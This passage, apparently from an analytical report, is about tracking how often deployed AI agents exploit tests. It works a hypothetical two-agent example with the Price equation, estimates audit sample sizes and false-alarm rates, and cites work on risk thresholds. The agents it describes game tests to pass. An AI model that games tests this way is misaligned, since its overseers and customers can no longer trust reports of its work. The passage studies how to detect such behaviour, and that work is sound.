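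A hypothetical example shows why a record of the overall exploit rate is not enough. Agent A exploits tests in 2 per cent of its tasks and agent B in 20 per cent. B initially handles 30 per cent of all tasks, so the overall rate is 7.4 per cent. A year later, B handles half the tasks, but an update has lowered its exploit rate to 10 per cent, and the overall rate is 6 per cent. Someone who saw only the overall rates would see that exploits had become less common, but not that customers were moving to the agent that exploits tests more often. The Price equation separates the change into a rise of 3.6 percentage points from customers moving to B and a fall of 5 points from the update. If updates stopped lowering B's exploit rate while customers kept moving to B, the overall rate would rise.

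Even this breakdown wouldn't show that customers chose B because of its exploits, since B might be cheaper. A company could test this by giving similar groups of customers two versions that differ only in the exploit, ideally with a closer match than the control in the routing experiment.

To detect a rise in the exploit rate from 2 to 3 per cent with reasonable reliability, the audits would have to cover about 3,800 randomly chosen outputs in each period. If they used an automatic auditor as accurate as the one Wang, Zhang and Shao used, people would have to check the cases it flagged. At a true exploit rate of 2 per cent, about four in five of those cases would be false alarms. The audits should also repeat a fixed set of problems, because a shift towards harder tasks could raise the exploit rate without any change in the agents.

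Two recent papers propose ways to turn such records into warnings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for a measurable test of when a deployment has become evolvable enough to justify controls on its replication. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three risk indicators from models of populations and ecosystems. Estimates of qw and R from deployed agents could also serve as warnings, with 1 as the warning level.
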